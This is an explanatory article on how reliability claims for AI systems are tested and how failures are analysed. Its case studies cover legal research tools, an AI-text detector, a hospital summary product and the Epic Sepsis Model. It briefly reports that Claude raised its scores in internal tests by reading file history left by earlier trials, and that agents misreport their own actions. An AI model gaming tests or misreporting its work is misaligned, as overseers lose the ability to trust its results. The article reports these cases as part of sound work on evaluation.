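# Failure Analysis of AI Systems and the Evidence Behind Reliability Claims

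## What a reliability claim says and how failures are analysed

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does its intended job over a stated period and under stated conditions. The idea comes from engineering, where regulators have long expected the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars to show how often and how badly their equipment fails. Companies now make similar statements about chatbots, medical software, driverless cars and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. A reliability claim is a statement about how often a system fails, and a failure analysis is an investigation into why it failed. The two are linked because people outside the company often learn what a claim was based on only after a failure.

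### The three parts of a claim

If a company advertises its customer-service assistant as "99% accurate", nobody outside the company could show the claim to be wrong, because it doesn't specify what the 99% is a percentage of. Suppose 1,000 customers ask one question each, and the assistant answers 900 correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines to answer the other 91. The company could truthfully advertise either 99%, the share of the 909 answers that were right, or 90%, the share of all 1,000 customers who got a right answer.

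*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. It calls these three requirements the reliability triangle.

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. An assistant that issues the correct refund but opens another customer's file in the process has failed too, and so has one that reaches a true conclusion from an invented source. Pan and his co-authors also count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the question to a person. By that rule, the assistant above could score 99.1%. A safety engineer may like the rule more than a customer who wanted an answer would, which is a good reason to state the rule next to the score.

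Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim is meant to hold. Small differences in these conditions can change a score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, on machines with different amounts of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the best-equipped and worst-equipped setups.

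The evidence for a reliability claim is the record of what somebody tested, how many times, on which version, and who judged the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST also wants every accuracy figure to come with a test set that resembles expected use and details of the method. A claim of "99% accurate" on its own gives no test set, method or time interval.

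### Kinds of test

Most evidence for reliability claims comes from a few standard kinds of test. An offline evaluation runs the system on a fixed set of tasks before release, without real users. An A/B test gives some real users the new version and others the old one, and compares the results. External validation is testing by people other than the developer, on data the developer did not use. In each, a grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether an answer is right.

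According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from January 2026, offline evaluations are quick and repeatable but create false confidence when the tasks do not match real use. A/B tests measure the effects on actual users, but they take days or weeks and cover only the changes a company chooses to deploy. Graders also make mistakes. When Anthropic first ran its model Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, the model scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive software setup around the model, it scored 95%.

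### Capability, reliability and failure rates

A system is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it consistently. Anthropic's guide expresses the difference as two questions for a test, "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" The answers can differ widely. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its runs and the runs are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding all three times.

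A vendor could truthfully advertise very different success rates for the same system, depending on how it counts success over repeated runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find the causes of faults in computer systems. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the right cause in at least one run for 89% of the scenarios, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for 51%.

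Average accuracy also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent which always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one which fails at random. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same research group explains that a buyer can send the failing tasks to a person if they are always the same 30 in 100, but not if any task may fail three times in ten. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the result is reason enough not to assume that a more capable model must be more reliable.

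A count of failures also differs from a failure rate, which is the count divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Pan and his co-authors show this with records of disengagements, when a car left autonomous mode, for self-driving cars on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, so Zoox looks about four times better by count alone. But Waymo's cars had covered roughly 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000. Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times Waymo's (0.593 against 0.083). The rate is still an imperfect measure of safety, since a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. For most other AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of exposure comparable to miles driven.

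### What a clean record proves

If a company tests its system n times and sees no failures, the tests establish an upper limit on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. The limit takes only a few lines to work out.

Let p be the true failure rate. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in every hundred requests will get through 100 tests without a single failure about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. If the system fails on 3% of requests, the chance of a clean run drops to just under 5%. By convention statisticians draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would be that unlikely:

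(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which medicine has used for decades, for instance to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a drug trial suffered. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for samples larger than 30.

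A hundred tests without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 3%. Supporting a claim of "99% accurate" takes about 300 tests without a failure, and a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the second claim would need about 4,700 tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, but these tests can't show whether it is. Claims about very rare failures need an enormous number of tests, which is why a driverless car must drive so many miles before its record is good evidence of its reliability.

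The rule also applies to subgroups, as the drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a given age or sex. If an assistant passed 3,000 tests but only 60 were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish speakers is 5%.

All this holds only under assumptions, each of which is hard to meet in AI testing. One is that the test cases are drawn at random from real use. The statistical guide that NIST's *New Report* introduced in February 2026 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, and even that population consists of questions like the benchmark's, which may not be what customers ask.

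The tests must also be independent. Asking a system the same question 3,000 times shows only how reliably it answers that question. Anthropic's guide warns that trials are not independent if they fail because of a shared limit, such as too little memory. A shared environment can also inflate a system's results. In some internal tests, Claude did better on certain tasks by reading the file history left by earlier trials.

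The system must also stay the same. Pan and his co-authors say that after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, the affected parts need testing again because the old evidence may no longer apply. A vendor that updates its model every two months has to start collecting evidence again each time, at least for the parts the update affected.

The formula also assumes that any failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any "zero events" result how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a grader misses half of all failures, the bound after a run with no detected failures is 6/n.

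### The four questions of a failure analysis

After a system fails, an investigator asks what happened, why it happened, why nobody caught it earlier, and what has to change to prevent it from happening again.

Engineers have turned these questions into routines. ASQ's *Eight Disciplines 8D*, from the American Society for Quality, describes one that is common in the car industry and has spread to healthcare and government. Software companies write postmortems, which are failure analyses by the organisation that ran the system. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines one as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up. Google's teams write them without blaming individuals, on the reasoning that people who fear punishment will hide problems. (Engineers also ask the questions in advance, by listing the ways a design could fail before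 anything has.)

The question organisations most easily skip is why nobody caught the fault. Google treats a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the incident manually, as sufficient reason for a postmortem. Slides from Google (2023) recommend including at least one follow-up item that improves detection if users found the problem first. The same slides quote Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a Google vice president, saying that to users "a postmortem without subsequent action is indistinguishable from no postmortem".

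An example from Pan and his co-authors shows how the questions apply to AI. A maintenance assistant retrieves a repair procedure that a newer one has replaced. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong. No component seems to have failed on its own. The search found a relevant document, the model reported it faithfully, and the technician followed instructions. The failure came from how they were combined, with nothing to check the procedure's date. Testing probably missed this because the test library contained no outdated procedures. Deleting the old document would fix only this case, while adding a date check and testing with outdated documents would also deal with the next one.

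### Why AI failures are harder to trace

Engineers usually start debugging ordinary software by reproducing the fault, since the same input gives the same error. This often doesn't work with language models, because a model normally picks each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers still vary when the randomness setting is at zero. In a passage from the article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lab attributes most of this variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the arithmetic rounds slightly differently for different batch sizes. These tiny differences can change one word, which then affects the rest of the answer. An engineer who reruns a failing request when the server is less busy may therefore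 not see the failure.

Failures of AI agents are harder to trace than those of ordinary programs, which tend to stop with an error message at the point of failure. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may show its effects only many steps later. An investigator who reads only the last few steps will probably blame the wrong one. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) adds that one visible fault can have several causes at once, in the model, the computers it runs on and the software that coordinates its steps. The records needed to separate these causes often do not exist or stay inside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis of incidents, but the EU had not yet said how to do it or what information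 to use.

An agent's own account of what it did is unreliable evidence, since agents misreport their actions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) used experiments instead. It rebuilt the settings of real security incidents, ran five models in them, and changed one thing at a time, such as the wording of the task or a note after a tool's output. It also cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with and without a single edit. An edit that removed the harm identified a cause. Whether an incident repeated depended mostly on the environment and the task, and much less on the model. That result comes from security incidents and may not carry over to other failures, such as wrong medical advice. Where it does hold, a reliability figure that names the model but not its operating conditions leaves out most of what decides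 whether the system fails.

Checking a repair uses the same arithmetic as checking a reliability claim. If a fault appears only occasionally, its absence after a fix may be luck. After ten clean reruns, the fault could still affect up to about a quarter of requests. Showing that it now affects fewer than 1 request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reruns.

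## Legal research tools and AI detectors sold on accuracy figures

Some companies advertise an accuracy figure precise enough to check, but publish little or none of the testing behind it. Buyers have to trust the figure until an outsider tests the product or a regulator asks for the evidence. American lawyers met this problem early, when their two main research services began selling AI tools that supposedly would not invent court cases.

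### What the legal research companies promised

The two services, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, launched assistants that answer legal questions in ordinary English between October 2023 and January 2024. Lawyers had reason to be wary of AI, since a New York lawyer had faced sanctions in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents something false as fact, as ChatGPT did in that case.

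LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, said in a February 2024 podcast that the technique behind the company's tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

That technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. With RAG, the software first searches a legal database for passages related to the question, then gives them to the model to answer from. This makes the model much less likely to invent a case. But the search can still find the wrong case, or the model can misread the right one, and in both cases the answer will still link to a real document.

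### The Stanford test

Neither company published a test to support its wording, so a team from Stanford and Yale ran one. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025; preprint May 2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller library of guides and articles for lawyers. They also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on the same questions without access to any legal database.

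Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including some from a bar exam course. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as how one federal circuit reads a statute or whether a later case had overturned a rule. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

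The team publicly registered the list of questions in March 2024 before running them, though it had already tried one. Registering in advance stops researchers from quietly dropping the questions that a product got right.

The researchers graded every answer by hand, using their own legal knowledge. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. An accurate answer had to be correct and supported by valid sources. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused the question or gave no sources. To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written criteria, without seeing the first grades, and agreed with them 85% of the time.

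| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI had one of the two lowest hallucination rates, which were similar, but mostly because it left questions unanswered. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth of its complete answers, Westlaw in 44%, and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across the whole set of questions. But the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when they gave a direct answer.

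Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The researchers suggest that this accounts for part of its higher error rate, because a longer answer contains more statements that can be wrong.

Most of the errors were harder to spot than an invented case. One Westlaw answer stated that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan. The case exists, but the Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI, when asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, cited a real case whose opinion was by another judge. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real decision and would have had to read it to discover the mistake.

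With only 202 questions, chance could shift the Lexis+ AI rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction and the Westlaw rate by 6 or 7. That uncertainty hardly matters for judging the claim "hallucination-free", since a few clear counterexamples refute it. It matters more for estimating how often the tools fail in a law office.

### The companies' objections

The first preprint left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the product Dahn had been talking about. It tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, which Thomson Reuters complained was not intended for this kind of legal research. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker made the same criticism. He gave the Westlaw tool one of the study's example questions, which wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case, and the tool corrected the mistake. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, replied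 in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then provided access, and the tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Dahn responded to the updated results for Thomson Reuters, writing that internal testing showed "an accuracy rate of approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". The company had tested the product on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford study found a higher error rate because it included types of question that Westlaw's users rarely or never ask. He also pointed out that the product's home page had always warned of occasional inaccuracies.

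That is a sensible way to run a test, but outsiders can't check the result because Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or define an accurate answer. Differences in the questions and the definition could each explain part of the gap between 90% and 42%. Stanford counted incomplete answers as failures. If Thomson Reuters counted only hallucinations as failures, the comparable Stanford figure would be 67%, which leaves 23 points for the choice of questions to explain.

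The choice of questions probably explains some of that too, though perhaps less than Dahn suggested. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which least resemble ordinary legal work, and less accurate on the kinds of question lawyers ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that they did not measure the failure rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because lawyers most need research on those, and they note that only the vendors know what customers ask.

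LexisNexis disputed the definition. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that the company's data suggested a much lower rate, and that "linked" meant the user could open the reference through a hyperlink. He said a missing link was a sign that LexisNexis could not validate the citation. By that definition, the company promised only that a linked source exists. The researchers replied that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard. They also cited a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had named cases decided in 2025, so it may not always have kept even that promise.

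Pfeifer added that LexisNexis had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test, and the researchers agree that their results do not cover it. LexisNexis later wrote that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". It also used the study in its marketing, advertising in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that the product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, the comparison that Thomson Reuters considered unfair.

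### Newer tests of legal tools

These results are more than two years old, and both companies have since updated the products tested. Later tests have covered different products or different tasks.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, a test of legal research that used 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% on a weighted scale that gave half the marks for accuracy and most of the rest for good sources. Practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. A tool that gets about a fifth of its answers wrong may therefore still do as well as the person it assists. The specialist products and ChatGPT were both about 80% accurate where they gave an answer, but the specialist products cited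 better sources.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results of Vals AI's legal research evaluation. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to show them, and are probably higher on average than the scores of all participants. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

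A Stanford group that included Ho tested the two market leaders again, on the narrower task of surveying the law of all fifty states on a single question. Both sell a feature for this, which Westlaw advertises as giving "current and thorough findings". Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these features in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that takes US Department of Labor attorneys over six months to compile. Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

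Westlaw found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were more reliable, but it found only 29% of the laws. It also changed half of its answers to 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

The researchers had built a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%, so they had an interest in the comparison. The answer key was also incomplete. The researchers checked all 181 cases in which STARA had apparently reported a nonexistent law, and found that in 135 of them the law was real and the government attorneys had missed it. That raised STARA's score to 92%. The commercial tools had too many errors to check in full, but on three questions that they did check, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false reports were correct. If that share held for all 596 of its apparent false reports, Westlaw's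 accuracy would rise by about 4 points, a small part of the gap.

The newest experiment tests the underlying models rather than the legal products. It focuses on the error that was hardest to spot in the Stanford study, citing a real case for something it does not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses a benchmark in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five rulings the court was citing. Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, and added a "none of these" option to every item. When no listed ruling was correct, six general-purpose language models still picked one between 38% and 86% of the time. The lowest rate, 30%, came from a newer type of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. That model also wrongly chose "none" for 26% of the items that had a correct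 ruling. The language models ran at low reasoning settings, so stronger setups may do better.

Courts keep finding these errors. One public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real source for a point it does not support. The tracker doesn't count how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. Many of the cases involve general chatbots, but some involve the specialist tools. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published on the legal research site LLRX, describes an April 2026 decision, *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

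Thomson Reuters released that version of CoCounsel in August 2025, and LexisNexis released its current assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Neither Vals AI nor Afane and colleagues tested either product on open-ended research questions like those in the 2024 study. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, attributes part of the difficulty to evaluations that appear slowly and measure different tasks, and to products that change faster than researchers can test them.

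### Workado's 98% detector

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against Workado over its accuracy claims for a tool that judges whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed "over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the claim was deceptive. The National Law Review's *Workado Settles FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations AI Accuracy* reports that, according to the agency, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content and the product "did no better than a coin toss". The agency blamed the data used to develop the detector. Workado had said that this data covered a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles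 FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the complaint alleged the company had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. A detector built that way might work on academic abstracts, but most of Workado's customers wanted to check other kinds of text.

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 blog posts, 50 of them written by AI, with a detector that is equally accurate on AI and human posts. At the advertised 98% accuracy, it flags 49 of the AI posts and 19 of the human ones, so more than a quarter of its flags are wrong. At 53%, it flags about 27 AI posts and 447 human ones, and about 94% of its flags are wrong. Even at the advertised accuracy, a flag would have been a poor basis for accusing a particular writer, and a buyer could not have known this from the accuracy figure alone.

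Workado settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's figures. The FTC finalized the order in August 2025. The company may not advertise how accurate or effective its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence for its claims.

### Pieces and one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, got into a dispute with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over a much smaller advertised failure rate. Pieces sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

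Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. Attorney General Ken Paxton called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate", as Healthcare Dive reported, and said they might have deceived hospitals.

By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If they found one, they would need to check about 470,000 in total without finding another. At two minutes per summary, the first 300,000 would take one person about five years of full-time work.

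Reviewing fewer summaries would support a much weaker claim. If a review of 3,000 found no severe errors, there could still be up to 5,400 among the 5.4 million, compared with fewer than 54 at the advertised rate. Pieces had certainly produced enough summaries to test its claim, but testing it would require checking them against patients' records, because a doctor who believes an error will not report it.

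The figure also depends on what counts as severe. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy would probably qualify, while one with the wrong admission date probably would not. Many errors fall in between, and a company that classifies its own errors can lower its severe error rate by narrowing the definition.

The settlement addressed this problem by requiring Pieces to explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces paid no financial settlement. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that its advertised rate was accurate, but no court ruled on the rate. The company also said that the agreement runs for five years and that the attorney general could end it after one.

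### The legal duty to have evidence

The FTC used Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and Texas used its general consumer protection law. Neither law is specific to AI, and both apply to an accuracy figure as they would to any other advertised fact about a product. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, a risk that Magesh and colleagues raised for companies advertising legal tools as free of hallucinations. The Stanford researchers did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but they warned that vendors were using the word "hallucination" in ways their customers might not expect.

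How much testing a company needs is less clear. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the standards for competent and reliable evidence about AI performance were still developing, and would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model. The FTC's order against Workado did at least make clear that good results on academic text do not support a claim about all text. By the same reasoning, a test showing that citations exist would not support a claim that they are correct.

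Legal authorities in the United States have since put more of the burden of checking citations on lawyers. According to Demir, California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and its state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing must vouch that its citations are not fabricated. These measures cover courts and the people who file documents, not the companies that sell the research tools. A lawyer who has to check every citation by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Without a published error rate for each kind of question, the lawyer can't tell which answers most need checking.

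## Medical AI checked after it reached patients

Hospitals, like law firms, often buy AI software based on the vendor's own accuracy figures. They have an advantage over law firms because they record what later happens to each patient and can compare the software's predictions with those outcomes. In the best-known case, researchers published such a comparison about three years after the software's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

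The software was the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the electronic health records that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient's symptoms are the start of sepsis.

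The original model is a fairly simple formula. Every 15 minutes it combines data from a patient's record, including any orders for antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that each hospital sets.

### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked Epic's model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had developed the model on data from three other health organisations.

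Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The alarm missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it went off in 18% of all stays. The model's AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sepsis cases an alarm catches against the share of other patients who set it off, at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, so it ranked more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

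The AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't show how many alarms the staff will get or how many will be right. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be sepsis. Both can be read from a table of what would happen to 1,000 hospital patients at the rates found in Michigan, with a threshold of 6:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis | Total |
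|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 22 out of 66, or 33%. The positive predictive value is 22 out of 181, or 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare illness. The alarm is right about 797 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 80%, but an alarm that never went off would be right about 934 of them, or 93%.

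Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 in 1,000 of a hospital's patients developed sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would catch about 7 of them and go off for about 167 patients without sepsis, so only 4% of alarms would be right. A vendor's figure for positive predictive value therefore means little to a hospital that doesn't know how common sepsis was where the vendor measured it.

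The workload grows if staff respond to more than the first alarm for each patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports the Michigan researchers' estimate that if staff re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, to catch sepsis in the next four hours, they would carry out 109 evaluations for each case found.

The Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alarms in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the pandemic may have changed the mix of patients so much that the model worked less well. It also points out that even accurate alarms can burden a short-staffed ward.

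### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic had tested its model on a large sample of 405,000 patient encounters. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the model's problem on how Epic decided who had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from hospital bills, and hospitals differ in how they bill for sepsis. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Singh objected that the model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it.

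The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The score rises at 12:15, and at 3 pm the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 3 pm will credit the model with a correct prediction nearly three hours ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

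Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the original model's results depended on such scores. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
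| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that staff had begun to treat or test for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's measured performance on the same patients ranged from excellent to no better than chance, depending on when the researchers stopped counting its predictions. The lowest figure may be slightly unfair to the model, because any model has fewer test results to work with early in a stay. But an alarm is most useful to a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis, and in 85% of the sepsis cases staff had begun testing or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

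### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, published by Healthcare IT News, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said they had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

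Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's alarms, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alarm would still have missed at least 67% of cases. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The objection about tuning is stronger, since a model can do worse at a hospital whose patients and record-keeping differ from those it was built on. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the original model as having fixed weights, so hospitals could apparently adjust little apart from the threshold. If good results did depend on tuning, Epic's published figures applied only to hospitals that had tuned the model.

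Epic also argued that the model exists to find patients whom staff would otherwise miss, and that at Michigan it would probably have found 183 of them. These patients, 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics in time and had set off the alarm. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays, or 38 for each of the 183. A hospital might accept that ratio for a condition this deadly, provided its staff still took the alarms seriously when 37 of every 38 gave them no new information.

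Epic also complained, in a reply quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and ignored two published studies of the model. Singh accepted the point about definitions and said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he thought its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Later work suggests that the choice of definition had a large effect on the model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues cite a test of the original model that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

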